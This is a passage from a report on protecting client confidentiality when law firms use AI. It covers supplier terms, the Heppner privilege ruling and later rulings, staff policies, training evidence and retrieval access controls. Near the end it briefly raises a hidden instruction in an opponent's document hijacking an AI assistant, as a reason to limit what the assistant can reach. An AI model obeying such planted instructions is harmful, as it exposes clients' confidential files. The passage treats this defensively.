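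Retention is the bigger practical problem, since anyone with access can read a stored copy word for word. Leben reports in *AI, Confidentiality, and the Stratified Legal Profession* that OpenAI and Anthropic both aim to remove consumers' deleted chats from their systems within 30 days, with exceptions such as legal obligations and chats flagged under certain rules. Courts can also order a supplier to produce whatever it still holds. In March 2026, according to ChatGPT Is Eating the World (2026), a blog that follows AI lawsuits, a magistrate judge ordered OpenAI to produce collections of 78 million and 10 million chat logs, after agreeing with its opponents how to remove identifying details. Removing those details may not protect a lawyer's chat, because a competitor could recognise a takeover from the price and the industry. Some suppliers will agree to keep nothing after returning an answer,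 but usually not for features that need a stored copy, such as saved chat history.

Suppliers often reserve the right to have staff read some conversations, mostly to investigate misuse. A criminal defence lawyer's files often describe violence and fraud, so they are probably more likely than most to be flagged automatically. The firm should ask who reads flagged text and whether it can turn this review off.

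Location terms fix the countries where the supplier stores and processes data, which affects which courts and governments can easily demand it. The firm also needs a list of subcontractors and a right to object to new ones. UK and EU law already provides some of this protection for personal data. A company that processes the data on a firm's behalf needs the firm's authorisation to bring in another processor, and must report a breach without undue delay. Those rules do not cover commercial secrets such as a bidder's price limit or a company's unpublished results, so the firm has to negotiate equivalent terms for them.

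Notice of a breach passes back along the same chain. If the hosting company, the model provider and the product company each have three days to notify the next party, the firm may learn of the breach nine days after the hosting company does.

### Consumer accounts, business accounts and self-hosted models

| | Consumer account | Business account | Self-hosted model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training on client text | Often allowed unless the user opts out | Contract usually forbids it | Firm decides |
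| Retention and deletion | Supplier's standard terms | Settings, plus negotiated terms for large customers | Firm decides, and must delete logs and backups itself |
| Control over users | Each user chooses their own settings | Administrator sets rules for everyone | Firm sets all the rules |
| What the firm must secure | Logins, settings and what staff paste | The same, plus configuration and checks on the supplier | Servers, networks, patches, model files, monitoring and incident response |

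A product's name is not a reliable guide to its data terms. The law firm Goodwin's *Proceed with Caution* (2026) warns that the public and enterprise versions of one tool may have significantly different data terms. According to Bloomberg Government's *Heppner Shows Attorney-Client Privilege’s Fragility in AI Era*, several products marketed for business or enterprise use give no more legal protection than consumer services. A firm therefore has to read the terms for the exact plan it buys, and read them again when the supplier changes them.

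A firm that hosts its own AI model does not need a model provider, but it takes on the security work the provider would have done. According to a guide from the Illinois ARDC, the state body that disciplines lawyers, the firm must secure the servers, separate the networks and restrict access to the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. It must also check that the model files are genuine, because people have downloaded malicious models from widely used sites. Large consultancies with their own engineers left basic security flaws in their AI platforms, so a ten-lawyer firm should not assume that it would do better. Running the model on one computer without an internet connection avoids much of this work. National Magazine's *Why some lawyers are turning off the internet to use AI* presents running one's own model as an option for Canadian lawyers who do not trust commercial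 platforms with client information, though they give up the strongest models.

### United States v. Heppner

Early in 2026 an American judge had to decide whether a user's chats with a consumer AI tool were privileged. Bradley Heppner, a former company executive, was charged with defrauding investors of more than $150 million. After he had received a grand jury subpoena and it was clear that he was the target of the investigation, he used Anthropic's Claude to write reports on his possible defences. His lawyers had not asked him to. FBI agents later searched his home and seized about 31 of these documents. Heppner claimed privilege, arguing that he had entered information from his lawyers, written the documents to talk to them, and then shared the contents with them.

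In *United States v. Heppner*, Rakoff (2026) rejected the claim of attorney-client privilege. Claude is not a lawyer, so Heppner's chats with it were not communications between a client and his lawyer, and the judge found that this alone defeated the claim. He also held that the chats were not confidential, because under its privacy policy Anthropic collected users' inputs and Claude's outputs, used them for training, and could disclose data to third parties, including regulators. The judge called the question of whether Heppner was seeking legal advice perhaps "a closer call", but decided it against him too, because no lawyer had directed the chats.

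Heppner also relied on the work-product doctrine, which protects material prepared for litigation. Rakoff held that the doctrine exists to protect lawyers' thinking, so it did not cover documents that a client wrote on his own initiative and that did not reflect his lawyers' strategy.

A footnote matters more to professional firms than the main holdings. Heppner's lawyers said the documents contained information they had given him. Rakoff replied in the footnote that any privilege in that information ended when Heppner shared it with Claude and Anthropic, just as if he had told any other third party. He added that the privacy policy gave Heppner no reason to expect secrecy. Better contract terms would address the point about the policy but not the one about third parties, which, taken literally, could apply to a law firm's business AI account and perhaps its email provider.

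Bridget McCormack, a former chief justice of Michigan, and Shlomo Klapper, who runs an AI company for courts, criticised the decision on this ground. According to Langan and colleagues, they argue that the judge treated software as a person who hears a secret, although courts have long accepted that cloud services can store confidential files. Langan and colleagues reply that a chatbot, unlike a word processor, may learn from its users' documents. That reply is weaker where the contract forbids training, and Anthropic's January 2026 policy let even consumers opt out of training. Rakoff did not discuss whether Heppner had that choice.

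Judge Rakoff left several questions open. According to the Washington Legal Foundation (2026), they include a lawyer's own use of AI, the use of tools that are not public, and a client's use of AI at a lawyer's direction. Rakoff wrote that if a lawyer had directed the client to use Claude, it might "arguably" have acted like a skilled professional working as the lawyer's agent. He cited *Kovel*, a 1961 case about an accountant who helped a lawyer advise a client. But a good contract cannot create privilege where the other elements are missing. The law firm Sidley's *Generative AI and Privilege* (2026) points out that an employee who discusses legal theories with a confidential company tool may still not be communicating with a lawyer.

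### Later rulings

Other courts have since protected AI chats, mostly as work product. In *Warner v. Gilbarco*, a federal court in Michigan refused to make a woman representing herself in an employment suit hand over material from her use of ChatGPT to prepare the case. Work-product protection ends when someone discloses material to an opponent, or in a way likely to reach one, and the court called AI programs "tools, not persons". A Colorado court agreed in *Morgan v. V2X* in March, but ordered the plaintiff to name the tool he used so that the other side could check its safeguards.

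In June, in *Tate Group*, the Texas Business Court extended protection to a company's principal who was represented by lawyers. According to *Courts Begin Shielding AI Prompts and Outputs From Discovery* (2026), by the law firm Spencer Fane, the court declined to follow *Heppner* because the Texas rule covers material that a party prepares for itself. The company still had to disclose the discovery materials and work product it had shared with ChatGPT, including documents covered by a protective order, which restricts what each side may do with the other's confidential files. A day later, in *Assini v. Hayward*, a New York state court blocked a subpoena for a self-represented defendant's prompts and held that using a commercial AI tool does not by itself waive protection.

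Inside Class Actions' *A Closer Look* (2026) cites two cases in which federal courts in northern California also treated lawyers' own prompts as work product. Expert witnesses' prompts have less protection, because the other side is entitled to test their methods. A magistrate judge in Connecticut ordered a party in *Conservation Law Foundation v. Shell Oil* to produce the prompts its expert had used to select documents, although the order was on hold in July. Minerva26's *The AI Prompts Your Expert Created Just Became Required Disclosures* (2026) reported in December that a district judge had reached the same view of an expert team's prompts, apparently in that case, and that nobody had kept a complete record of them.

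These are trial-court decisions, and none of them settled the hardest question for law firms, which is whether a firm waives privilege by putting a client's letters into a business AI account. A client can lose privilege by telling one outsider, whereas work-product protection often survives such disclosures. Loring, Lee and Ryan (2026), in *Same Week, Different Frameworks*, consider enterprise-grade terms and a lawyer's direction the two strongest defences and advise firms to document both from the first day.

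English law is also unsettled. In its remark about ChatGPT and the public domain, the Upper Tribunal contrasted ChatGPT with "closed source" tools and, as quoted by Osborne Clarke, gave Microsoft Copilot as an example. But Copilot, like ChatGPT, comes in consumer and business versions. The Law Gazette notes that the tribunal was dealing with lawyers' conduct and did not make a binding ruling on privilege.

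### Instructions from courts and clients

A firm may have good terms with its AI supplier and still lack permission to use the tool on a particular document. In *Airbnb v. Tillman*, decided in Kansas on 2 December 2026, the restriction came from a protective order. Alan Tillman, who was defending himself in a trademark suit, had agreed to the order, which required him to certify safeguards in writing before he submitted Airbnb's confidential files to an AI tool. He kept the files on his own hard drive and gave OpenAI's Codex, an AI agent, access to the folder. His defence was that "Nothing has been uploaded" (Robinson, 2026, *Kansas court says an AI agent's folder access was submission*). Magistrate Judge Jennifer Wieland held that giving the agent access counted as submitting the files. She barred him from using AI on Airbnb's confidential material and ordered him to pay Airbnb's reasonable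 expenses for briefing the sanctions motion, but refused to ban him from using AI elsewhere in the case.

The order also required Tillman to certify that he could delete all the confidential information from the tool. He told Airbnb that he could erase his own folder but could not vouch for what the provider retained or backed up. Most law firms would be in the same position without a deletion clause that covers backups, so a lawyer should check the supplier's terms before agreeing to such an order.

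Clients set similar limits through outside-counsel guidelines, the standing rules a company gives to the firms it hires. These may require particular tools or forbid some uses, and they can be stricter than the conduct rules. Suppose a bank forbids AI on its matters without written consent. The written rule doesn't enforce itself, so someone has to record it against every matter for the bank, and the IT department has to turn the assistant off for those files. An associate who joins the team later then cannot break the rule by accident. The firm also has to compare the client's terms with its supplier's. If the bank wants notice of a breach within 24 hours and the supplier has 72 hours to report one, the firm may be unable to meet the bank's deadline.

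Firms also need to give clients some instructions. In *More lawyers tackle client AI use before beginning work*, Robert (2026) reports that more clients are turning to AI for legal guidance before they approach a lawyer. After *Heppner*, a lawyer who learns that a client has done this should immediately tell them not to enter the lawyer's advice into consumer chatbots.

### Questionnaires and certificates

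Many clients send a security questionnaire before they send any work. The Association of Corporate Counsel, which represents in-house lawyers, published model security controls for outside law firms in 2017, covering areas such as encryption, breach reporting and the return or destruction of files. It also has an AI questionnaire. A questionnaire works as a control partly because someone at the firm has to find out the answers, and partly because the client can write them into the contract. Its weakness is that the firm is describing itself on a single date, and often copies last year's answers. Questions whose answers the client can check are more useful than questions about policy. For example, a client can check in a contract which company runs the model and how many days it keeps the client's text, whereas almost every firm will say that it takes confidentiality seriously.

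Suppliers and firms often answer with certificates. ISO 27001 is the international standard for managing information security. To certify an organisation, an outside auditor checks that it assesses its risks, chooses controls and reviews them. ISO 42001, published in 2023, is the equivalent standard for managing AI systems, including their effects on people. SOC 2 is an accountant's report rather than a certificate. A Type 1 report covers the design of the controls on a given date, and a Type 2 report also covers whether they worked over a period of months.

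All three are evidence of organised management, and a supplier that has none deserves more questions, but they are weak evidence about any particular product. An ISO certificate's scope may cover one office or an older service and leave out the AI tool. A SOC 2 report may exclude subcontractors, and usually assumes that customers configure certain controls themselves. An auditor will check that a company commissions penetration tests, but these can miss a serious flaw, as McKinsey's did. None of these documents shows whether the supplier may train on client text. It is useful to read the scope, the dates and the exceptions the auditor found, and to check the contract for what the documents don't cover.

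### Small firms

Large firms have procurement staff and security officers to do all this. Walter (2026) observes in *AI policy your bar association wrote is for BigLaw* that one lawyer does all of those jobs in a solo practice. In *Can Small-Firm Lawyers Use AI Without Compromising Client Confidentiality?*, Diab (2026) describes small-firm lawyers who find ChatGPT and Claude useful and fairly cheap but do not know whether they may upload client documents.

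Leben, a former appellate judge who teaches legal ethics, argues that the profession has read its rules too strictly. The ABA's commentary lists cost among the factors for judging reasonable efforts, but its 2024 opinion on AI leaves cost out of its list of those factors. Leben also notes that in 1999 the ABA let lawyers use unencrypted email, even though system administrators could read it, because law and company policy limited that access. By the same reasoning, a solo lawyer who pays for a consumer service, turns off training on her data, limits what she enters and checks every answer may well have done enough. Leben writes that enterprise tools may be safer, but that this does not make them ethically required.

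He gives an example of inexpensive precautions. A lawyer with thousands of pages of medical records could open a separate workspace, upload only the records she needs, ask for summaries that use false names, move the summaries to the main file and delete the workspace. This takes discipline, and a busy lawyer may skip a step.

A patient whose records leak suffers the same harm whether her lawyer works alone or with a thousand colleagues. Leben partly accepts this objection, since he would require enterprise protection, or no AI at all, for the most sensitive material. His argument also concerns professional discipline, and courts and clients can ask for more. In *Morgan*, the judge acknowledged that her order would bar self-represented litigants from most mainstream consumer tools and might leave them unable to afford the alternatives, but she imposed much of it anyway. A small-firm lawyer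 could also satisfy the conduct rules and still lose an argument about privilege, because the court in *Heppner* relied partly on consumer terms.

The gap in access may be narrower than the word "enterprise" suggests. Tillman, who had no firm, told Airbnb that his ChatGPT account had been on at least the Business plan throughout the federal case. He could buy the plan but could not negotiate its terms or check the provider's backups. For routine work, Leben's position seems right, and a bar would help small firms more by publishing a short list of acceptable standard terms than by issuing another warning. For a takeover or a sealed file, a lawyer who cannot get adequate terms should keep the document out of the tool.

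### Insurance

Professional indemnity insurance pays when a client sues over a firm's mistake, and cyber insurance covers costs such as investigating a breach. Insurers have begun to ask about AI on their renewal forms, typically which tools the firm uses, whether it has a policy on using them and who checks the output. A careless answer can be costly, as it can on a client's questionnaire, because in many places an insurer may reduce or refuse payment if the firm misdescribed its practices.

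Some insurers have drafted exclusions for AI. In 2025 the American insurer W. R. Berkley wrote one for professional and directors' liability policies that would remove cover for almost any claim arising from AI. Verisk, which supplies standard wording to American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in January 2026, but these are for general liability policies, which mostly do not cover professional mistakes. An exclusion like Berkley's would therefore hurt a law firm far more. English solicitors have some protection because their regulator sets minimum terms for compulsory indemnity insurance, which restrict what insurers may exclude. Insurers have more freedom over the cover that large firms buy above the compulsory amount, so those firms need to read the AI wording in each policy.

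## Staff rules, training and checking of AI work

Insurers and clients ask whether a firm has an AI policy because staff decide many times a day what to put into a tool and whether to rely on its output. A policy protects clients only if staff know its rules and have time to follow them.

### The parts of an AI policy

A policy usually starts with a list of approved tools. The list should name the exact plan as well as the product, because data terms differ between plans. Staff also need a quick way to request a tool that isn't on the list, because people with deadlines will not wait months for a committee to decide.

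The policy then has to say which information may go into which tool. A simple scheme might have four levels:

| Information | Example | Where staff may use it |
|---|---|---|
| Public | A published judgment or annual report | Any approved tool |
| Internal | A training manual | Approved business tools |
| Client confidential | A draft contract, a ledger | Tools approved for client data, if the client's instructions allow it |
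| Restricted | A bid price, unannounced results, a sealed court file | Only with the consent of the partner in charge, or not at all |

Even the first level needs some care, because a string of searches about one listed company can reveal that somebody plans to bid for it.

Local rules and client instructions complicate firm-wide policies on AI use. Leong (2026), in *Do Androids Dream of Billable Hours?*, notes that West Virginia's ethics opinion is stricter than most because it requires lawyers to get a client's written informed consent before entering confidential data into a generative AI tool. In the Thomson Reuters Institute's *2026 AI in Professional Services Report* (2026), 40% of professionals said that some clients had told them to use AI on their work while others had told them not to. A single rule cannot satisfy both groups of clients, so the policy has to direct staff to the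 instructions for each matter.

A list of prohibited uses works best when it is short and specific. For example, staff can understand a rule against recording calls without everyone's consent even if they don't know how an AI notetaker works. The rule would cover a case that Peter Wright, who runs the law firm Digital Law, described to Goodman of the Law Gazette. A client's AI assistant joined video meetings and recorded everything. Other people on the call could not turn the recording off, and had to open an account with the provider to get a copy.

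The policy must also specify who checks AI output. In a letter to a bankruptcy court, the Wall Street law firm Sullivan & Cromwell (2026) quoted its office manual, under which lawyers "must independently check all answers, case citations, and other information or work product" they receive from an AI program. They may not send anything to a court, regulator or client without exercising professional judgement and oversight.

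This rule clearly requires the lawyer who uses the tool to check everything. The passage in the letter doesn't specify how to check a citation or whether a second person must check it too, and a supervisor would struggle to tell afterwards whether an associate had obeyed the rule. A rule that requires a record is easier to audit. For example, the drafter could open each source, mark the passage that supports the point and save it with the draft. A colleague who did not write the draft could then compare the marked passages with the draft.

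Managers and supervisors also have duties. The New York State Bar Association's *Legal Ethics Guidelines for Lawyers’ Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), which its delegates approved on 31 October, include separate guidelines for firm managers, direct supervisors and subordinate lawyers. People who check AI work need enough time to do it. Law360's *2 Attys Fined For AI Citation Errors But Local Counsel Spared* describes a Delaware case in which a magistrate judge found that three lawyers had broken conduct rules over a brief with AI-generated authorities. The judge fined only two. The third, the local counsel, had received the brief at the last minute but took responsibility for its errors. A policy could prevent such late handovers by setting a minimum time between the final draft and the filing.

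The firm needs to hear about mistakes quickly. If an associate pastes a client's file into the wrong tool, someone may still be able to delete it, and the client's contract may give the firm only a day to report the leak. The policy should name one person to call. It should also treat an honestly reported mistake more leniently than a hidden one, because staff who expect punishment for every mistake will keep quiet. The law firm Debevoise makes a similar point about fraud in *Risk of AI Abuse by Corporate Insiders Presents Challenges for Compliance Departments* (2024), noting that companies can tell staff they will never get into trouble for following the verification procedure, even when a request seems to come from an executive. Sanctions are still appropriate for people who break the rules knowingly or repeatedly, and can range from retraining to a fine or dismissal.

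### Shadow AI and the limits of a ban

Staff use unapproved AI mostly because it saves them time. More than half of the professionals in the Thomson Reuters Institute's survey used public tools such as ChatGPT for work, but only 40% said their organisation used generative AI. Some must therefore have used public tools at organisations with no AI programme of their own. This did not necessarily break any rules, since an employer may have no rule or may allow public tools for harmless tasks.

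The simplest response is to ban AI tools such as ChatGPT and block their websites. *Your Biggest Insider Threat Is No Longer Human* (2026), a paper by the consultancy BRG, warns that this can push employees towards less familiar and riskier platforms. Employees can also get around the block. A consultant who cannot open ChatGPT on her office laptop can email confidential slides to her personal account and upload them to ChatGPT on her phone. The firm then has no record of what she uploaded, and the slides are also in her personal mailbox.

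A ban on unapproved AI tools works better when the firm offers a useful alternative. Addleshaw Goddard, a UK law firm, built an internal tool called AGPT, and its head of innovation, Michael Kennedy, told Goodman in early 2025 that this helps the firm avoid unapproved use. That is the firm's own view, and it published no count of unapproved use before and after. The reasoning is sound, however, as long as the approved tool is nearly as good as the one staff have at home.

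Shadow AI can also appear when a supplier or another team switches on an AI feature in software the firm already uses. In an example from BRG, Google had told developers for years that certain access keys for its cloud service were not secret, so companies put them in the public code of their websites. If a team later enabled Gemini, Google's AI model, in the same project, those keys could give outsiders access to uploaded files. BRG cites an analysis that found 2,863 live keys exposed in public. A policy should therefore require approval for turning on an AI feature as well as for buying a new tool.

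The cost of shadow AI is hard to measure. BRG cites IBM's 2025 study of data breaches, which found that shadow AI contributed to 20% of breaches and added an average of $670,000 to their cost. IBM sells security services, and the study covered many industries. Organisations with a lot of unapproved AI may also have weaker security in general, so shadow AI may not have caused all of the extra cost.

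### How many firms have rules and training

Three surveys from 2026 asked lawyers about the use or management of AI, and each sponsor sells to law firms. *Full Generative AI Rollout More Than Doubles at US Law Firms* (Blake, 2026) summarises a report by Best Lawyers, which publishes rankings of firms. *AI Adoption Is Outpacing How Firms Manage It* (Heidrick, 2026) presents results from 8am, the legal software company that employs Heidrick. *Law firms and in-house teams face "AI governance gap"* (Hilborne, 2026) reports on a survey by LexisNexis, which sells legal research and AI tools.

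| Sponsor and report | Sample | Use of AI | Rules and training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best Lawyers (Blake) | 5,753 US firms | 28% of firms with 20 or more lawyers have fully implemented generative AI | 47% have clear policies for client matters; 63% train staff on risks and limitations |
| 8am (Heidrick) | Over 1,300 legal professionals | 69% use general-purpose AI tools for work | 9% have a written, actively enforced policy; 54% have no structured training |
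| LexisNexis (Hilborne) | 543 UK lawyers, including in-house lawyers | 34% use AI daily and 32% several times a week | 18% say AI governance has no clear owner |

The gap between 47% and 9% arises partly because 8am counted only written policies that firms actively enforce. The samples probably differ as well. According to Blake, 95% of firms with at least 150 lawyers have clear policies, compared with 26% of solo practitioners. The figure for large firms was 19% a year earlier. Such a large jump suggests that the question or the mix of respondents changed, although many firms surely did write policies in that time. Firms also have a reason to look well run when they answer a ranking company.

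Figures for other professions cover AI use more than rules. Thomson Reuters surveyed 1,816 professionals in law, tax, audit and related fields in March and April, according to Legal Tech Monitor's *Thomson Reuters Future of Professionals Report Warns of Widening Gap* (2026). Bacudo (2026) reports in *Thomson Reuters warns of AI execution gap in firms* that 74% use AI tools every week.

These figures don't measure whether staff obey the rules. The LexisNexis result on ownership is perhaps the most worrying, because a lawyer who doesn't know who runs AI governance may also not know whom to call after a mistake.

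### Software that enforces the rules

Firms can back up their policies with software. A web filter blocks unapproved sites on the firm's devices. Data loss prevention software inspects what staff type, paste or upload. It may look for patterns such as bank account numbers, for words on a list of client names and deal code names, or for passages that match documents in the firm's files. When it finds a match, it can warn the user, block the text or alert the security team.

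These tools enforce some rules better than others. They can recognize a bank account number by its fixed format, but a client's negotiating position can be written in any words, and an associate who paraphrases a memorandum will probably get past the scanner. A scanner that flags client names will also produce many false alarms, because almost every legitimate prompt in a law firm concerns a client. The software also cannot monitor what staff do on personal phones.

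Monitoring intrudes on staff privacy. People ask chatbots about their health, their debts and whether they have grounds for a complaint against their manager, sometimes on a work account. Even their work questions show what they don't know. A trainee who thinks partners read her prompts may switch to her own phone, where the firm can't monitor them. In the UK and the EU, data protection law requires employers to tell staff about monitoring, have a lawful basis for it and keep it proportionate. An employer that wants to read prompts will usually also have to assess the risks to staff in writing first.

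A log of every prompt also puts clients at risk, because it is another store of their secrets and a reviewer who reads all of it will see information from both sides of every ethical wall. A firm can reduce both risks by keeping only the prompts that triggered an alert, deleting them after a short period and letting very few people read them. A warning on the user's own screen is even less intrusive, because no colleague has to read the prompt.

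### Three firms whose staff broke the rules

On 9 April 2026 Sullivan & Cromwell filed an emergency motion in New York for the liquidators of Prince Global Holdings. Another law firm, Boies Schiller Flexner, told it about errors in the motion. On 18 April Andrew Dietderich, a Sullivan & Cromwell partner, apologised to the judge in a letter, which Bloomberg Law reported in *Top Law Firm Apologizes to Bankruptcy Judge for AI Hallucination* (2026). He wrote that the motion contained AI "hallucinations", which include invented cases and misquoted authorities, and that the firm's lawyers had not followed its AI policy.

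The firm gives lawyers access to generative AI only after they complete two training modules, and it tracks completion. If this restriction worked, whoever used the tool had already taken training that told them to "trust nothing and verify everything". The firm's ordinary review of citations also missed the errors. Dietderich did not explain why, but the motion was urgent, and haste could have weakened both the effect of the training and the review.

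Above the Law's *Sullivan & Cromwell Files Emergency ‘Please Don’t Sanction Us’* (2026) counted roughly 40 corrections across the motion and related papers. The firm said that people made some of the mistakes. In one case, the motion attributed a quotation to a decision called *Soundview Elite*. The corrected version replaced the quotation with a paraphrase and changed the volume and year of the citation. A checker who confirmed only that the case exists would have missed the false quotation.

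Deloitte Australia's failure involved a consulting report for the Australian government. Paoli (2025) reported in Fortune that it cited nonexistent academic papers and included an invented quotation from a court judgment, all allegedly generated by AI. A government spokesperson quoted by CFO Dive put Deloitte's refund at more than A$97,000, on a contract originally worth about A$440,000. In a letter of apology, Deloitte (2025) accepted that "appropriate review and oversight processes were not followed". The letter does not mention AI or explain which steps staff skipped.

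According to Outlook Business' *KPMG Australia Partner Fined $7,000 for Using AI to Cheat in Training*, a partner at KPMG Australia uploaded the reference manual for an AI training course to an AI tool to help answer a question. The manual was an internal document, so uploading it broke the firm's rules on AI. The Irish Times' *KPMG partner in Australia fined over using AI to pass AI test* (2026) reported that the firm fined the partner A$10,000 and made the partner retake the test. None of the reports suggests that client data was involved.

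KPMG caught the partner. HCAMag's *KPMG partner fined over AI exam breach* reports 28 AI-related cases at the firm that financial year, after it introduced new monitoring tools in 2024. Nobody outside KPMG knows how many others the tools missed. Staff had also cheated before they had chatbots. Soyoung Ho's *U.S. Audit Regulator Disciplines KPMG Australia for Cheating by its Auditors* reports that an American regulator fined the firm US$450,000 in 2021 after auditors cheated on internal tests. Firms should therefore be cautious about treating completion records as proof that their staff understand AI.

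The public record consists almost entirely of failures, because when a policy works, an associate deletes a false citation and nobody hears about it. These cases therefore don't prove that policies are useless. Even so, by April 2026 the researcher Damien Charlotin had catalogued more than a thousand court cases involving AI hallucinations, according to Above the Law.

### Evidence on training

Security training has a longer record than AI training, and researchers have tested it more rigorously. Most of that research concerns phishing, in which an attacker sends a fraudulent message to trick someone into clicking a link or giving up a password. *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice* (Ho, Mirian and colleagues, 2025) analysed a randomised experiment at UC San Diego Health, a large healthcare organisation in California.

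The experiment covered 19,789 employees over eight months in 2023. The organisation randomly assigned each employee to one of five groups and sent them one fake phishing email a month, drawn from a set of ten. In four of the groups, anyone who clicked the link saw a training page with either written tips or an interactive exercise. The training was either generic or tailored to that email. Anyone who clicked in the fifth group, the control, saw only an error message.

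Employees in the training groups clicked less often, but only by 1.7 percentage points on average, a relative reduction of about 9.5%. The content of the email mattered far more. About 2% of recipients clicked on a message about their Outlook password, while about 31% clicked on one about vacation policy. By the end of the study, 56% of all employees had clicked at least once.

One reason for the small effect is that few people read the training. More than half of the sessions ended within ten seconds, and employees completed only 24% of all sessions. Those who finished an interactive exercise had 19% lower odds of later clicking on a phishing link than those who started one and left. This could mean that the exercise works, or that careful people are more likely to finish exercises. Ho and colleagues lean towards the first explanation, because people who finished the written tips showed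 no such improvement.

The employees also had to take a general security course every year. Ho and colleagues found no significant link between how recently people had taken it and whether they clicked. This is weaker evidence than the experiment because it compares recent training with older training, not with no training. The result would look the same if the course had taught people something they never forgot.

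The findings on phishing training may only partly apply to AI. A phishing email is designed to deceive, whereas an associate who pastes a contract into a chatbot knows what she is doing but may not know that the firm forbids it. Training can fix ignorance of a rule more easily than it can teach people to spot a good forgery. A firm can also ensure that everyone takes the course by requiring it before granting access, as Sullivan & Cromwell does, while at UC San Diego Health only people who clicked a phishing link saw the training page.

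The results on attention probably apply to professional firms too. Busy people click through compulsory material in a law firm as they do in a hospital, and completion records don't show who did so. Ho and colleagues also describe an earlier study in which trained staff did no better than staff who received only an email warning about the consequences of failing again. If most of the benefit comes from being reminded, a short warning when someone pastes client text into a tool may achieve more than another annual course. Nobody seems to have tested this with AI tools in a professional firm.

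Training on one kind of deception may not help much with another. In November 2026 attackers broke into four leading Canadian law firms by telephone. Lawyers took urgent calls that seemed to come from their own IT departments, about a software update or an expired password, according to a newspaper report quoted in *Four Canadian Law Firms Hacked* (Bressler, 2026). A course on suspicious emails would have been of limited use to them.

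### How well people check AI output

Checking AI work is harder than following a rule about data because it requires sustained attention to text that looks finished. In 2023, researchers from Harvard and other universities ran an experiment with 758 BCG consultants. They used a business problem on which they expected GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, to give misleading answers. Consultants who used GPT-4 were 19 percentage points less likely to reach the correct answer than those who worked without it. GPT-4 users who had received a short introduction to the tool did worse than those who had not.

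The introduction was mostly about how to write prompts, so a course on checking might still help. GPT-4 is also long out of date. Current models make fewer mistakes, which reduces the harm from careless checking but may also make people more careless, since a reviewer who has found nothing wrong in fifty drafts is likely to read the next one quickly. Above the Law argues that this has already begun in law firms, where people join the process later and edit a nearly complete AI draft with "a slightly lighter red pen". That is a commentator's opinion, though it fits what happened at Sullivan & Cromwell.

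In the LexisNexis survey, 83% of lawyers were concerned about inaccurate or fabricated information, up from 57% in 2024, but 81% felt more comfortable with AI that draws on legal sources, according to LexisNexis' *Scaling up*. Such tools reduce the risk of invented cases, but they can still misquote a real case or misstate what it decided. Leong lists both among the errors that lawyers need to look for. If lawyers check the output less because the citations are real, the remaining errors will be the ones that take longest to find.

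A firm can measure how well its reviewers check AI work by planting a few known errors in practice drafts and counting how many the reviewers find. To find out whether a training course helps, it could train half of the reviewers first and compare how many errors each group finds. This would take some billable hours, but the firm would learn far more than it would from the course's completion rate.

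### Deliberate misuse by insiders

Policies and training are aimed at employees who mean well, but an AI assistant can help those who don't to get round an ethical wall. Debevoise describes how an employee could use a company chatbot to extract confidential information from behind a barrier while appearing to make routine enquiries. Suppose an associate on a bank's team wants to know about a rival team's takeover. He asks the assistant to summarise the firm's recent work in the mining industry, and the answer mentions an unannounced bid. If questioned, he could say he was preparing a pitch. Without the assistant, he would have had to know that the file existed and find a way to open it.

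AI can also help insiders forge approvals. An employee who knows which manager must authorise a payment, and how that manager writes and speaks, can now produce a convincing email or voice message. Goodman cites a January 2024 fraud in which outsiders used an AI-generated video call with a fake senior manager to persuade an executive at the engineering firm Arup to send them £20 million. Debevoise recommends that two people authorise high-risk transactions, which helps as long as each confirms the request separately through a channel the requester did not choose.

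It is unclear how often insiders misuse AI in these ways. Debevoise described the risk but cited no actual case of a chatbot breaching an information barrier, though a careful insider would leave little trace. Figures for all types of insider incidents suggest that carelessness is the larger problem. BRG cites a 2026 study by the Ponemon Institute and DTEX, which sells software for detecting insider threats. Negligence accounted for more than half of the losses, while malicious incidents made up 27% of cases, at an average cost of $4.7 million.

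A policy can ban staff from seeking information from behind a wall by any means, so that asking is a breach even if the assistant reveals nothing. For tools that hold price-sensitive information, Debevoise suggests monitoring prompts automatically and passing suspicious ones to compliance staff. These measures may deter the associate, and they give the firm grounds to dismiss him, but they can't restore confidentiality if the assistant has already revealed the bid to him.

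## Limiting the client data an AI system can reach

Data access controls determine which documents can enter the model's input, because anything in the input can turn up in the answer. A firm can dismiss an associate who uses the assistant to obtain a rival team's bid, but only after the bid has been disclosed. Preventing the assistant from searching that team's files would have kept the bid secret.

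### How retrieval works

Before anyone asks a question, the firm's retrieval software builds an index. It copies the text of each document out of the document system, splits the text into passages of perhaps a few hundred words, and converts each passage into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. Passages on similar subjects get similar numbers. The index usually also stores the passages themselves and facts about each document, such as its matter number.

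When a lawyer asks a question, the software converts the question into an embedding too and searches for the nearest passages. It then selects perhaps ten of them, sometimes after a second model has re-ranked the results, and adds them to the model's input with the question. This process doesn't check permissions unless someone adds that step, so a passage from another client's file can rank first because that client had the same problem. Arceo and Narsing (2026), in *Securing the Agent*, call this the gap between relevance and authorisation.

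The software can check permissions at each of the four steps:

| Step | Possible check | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Indexing | Leave out documents that no AI tool may use, and attach the matter, client and access list to every passage | Permissions change after the software copies them |
| Search | Search only passages that this user may use for this task | Some passages carry wrong labels or none |
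| Selection | Compare each passage with the document system's current permissions | The search never reached the best permitted passages |
| Insertion | Confirm that everyone who will receive the answer may see each passage | The conversation already contains restricted facts |

A careful design checks permissions at more than one point. Suppose a firm puts up an ethical wall at nine in the morning, but the index copies new permissions only overnight. If the AI system checks only the index, staff behind the wall can still reach the restricted documents through it all day. A second check against the document system, made when the AI system selects documents, prevents this.

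### The access rule

The checks need a rule for which documents are permitted. A firm can write it as the intersection of four sets:

A = U ∩ R ∩ M ∩ C

U is the set of documents the user may open, R the set the agent's role allows, M the set the matter covers, and C the set the client permits the firm to use with this tool. The symbol ∩ means the documents that two sets share, so A contains only documents that belong to all four sets.

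Suppose an associate can open 40,000 documents. The firm set up its AI assistant to review contracts, so the assistant's role covers 12,000 of them and excludes personnel files and billing records. Of those 12,000, 900 belong to the matter she is working on, and the client has barred AI from 100 board papers among the 900. The assistant can reach only the 800 documents that all these limits allow, which is 2% of what the associate can open. A hidden instruction in an opponent's document could therefore expose at most 800 documents instead of 40,000.

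Real sets overlap less neatly. If the associate cannot open 30 of those 800 documents, the assistant gets 770, which is not the size of any of the four sets. The software therefore has to test each document against every condition.

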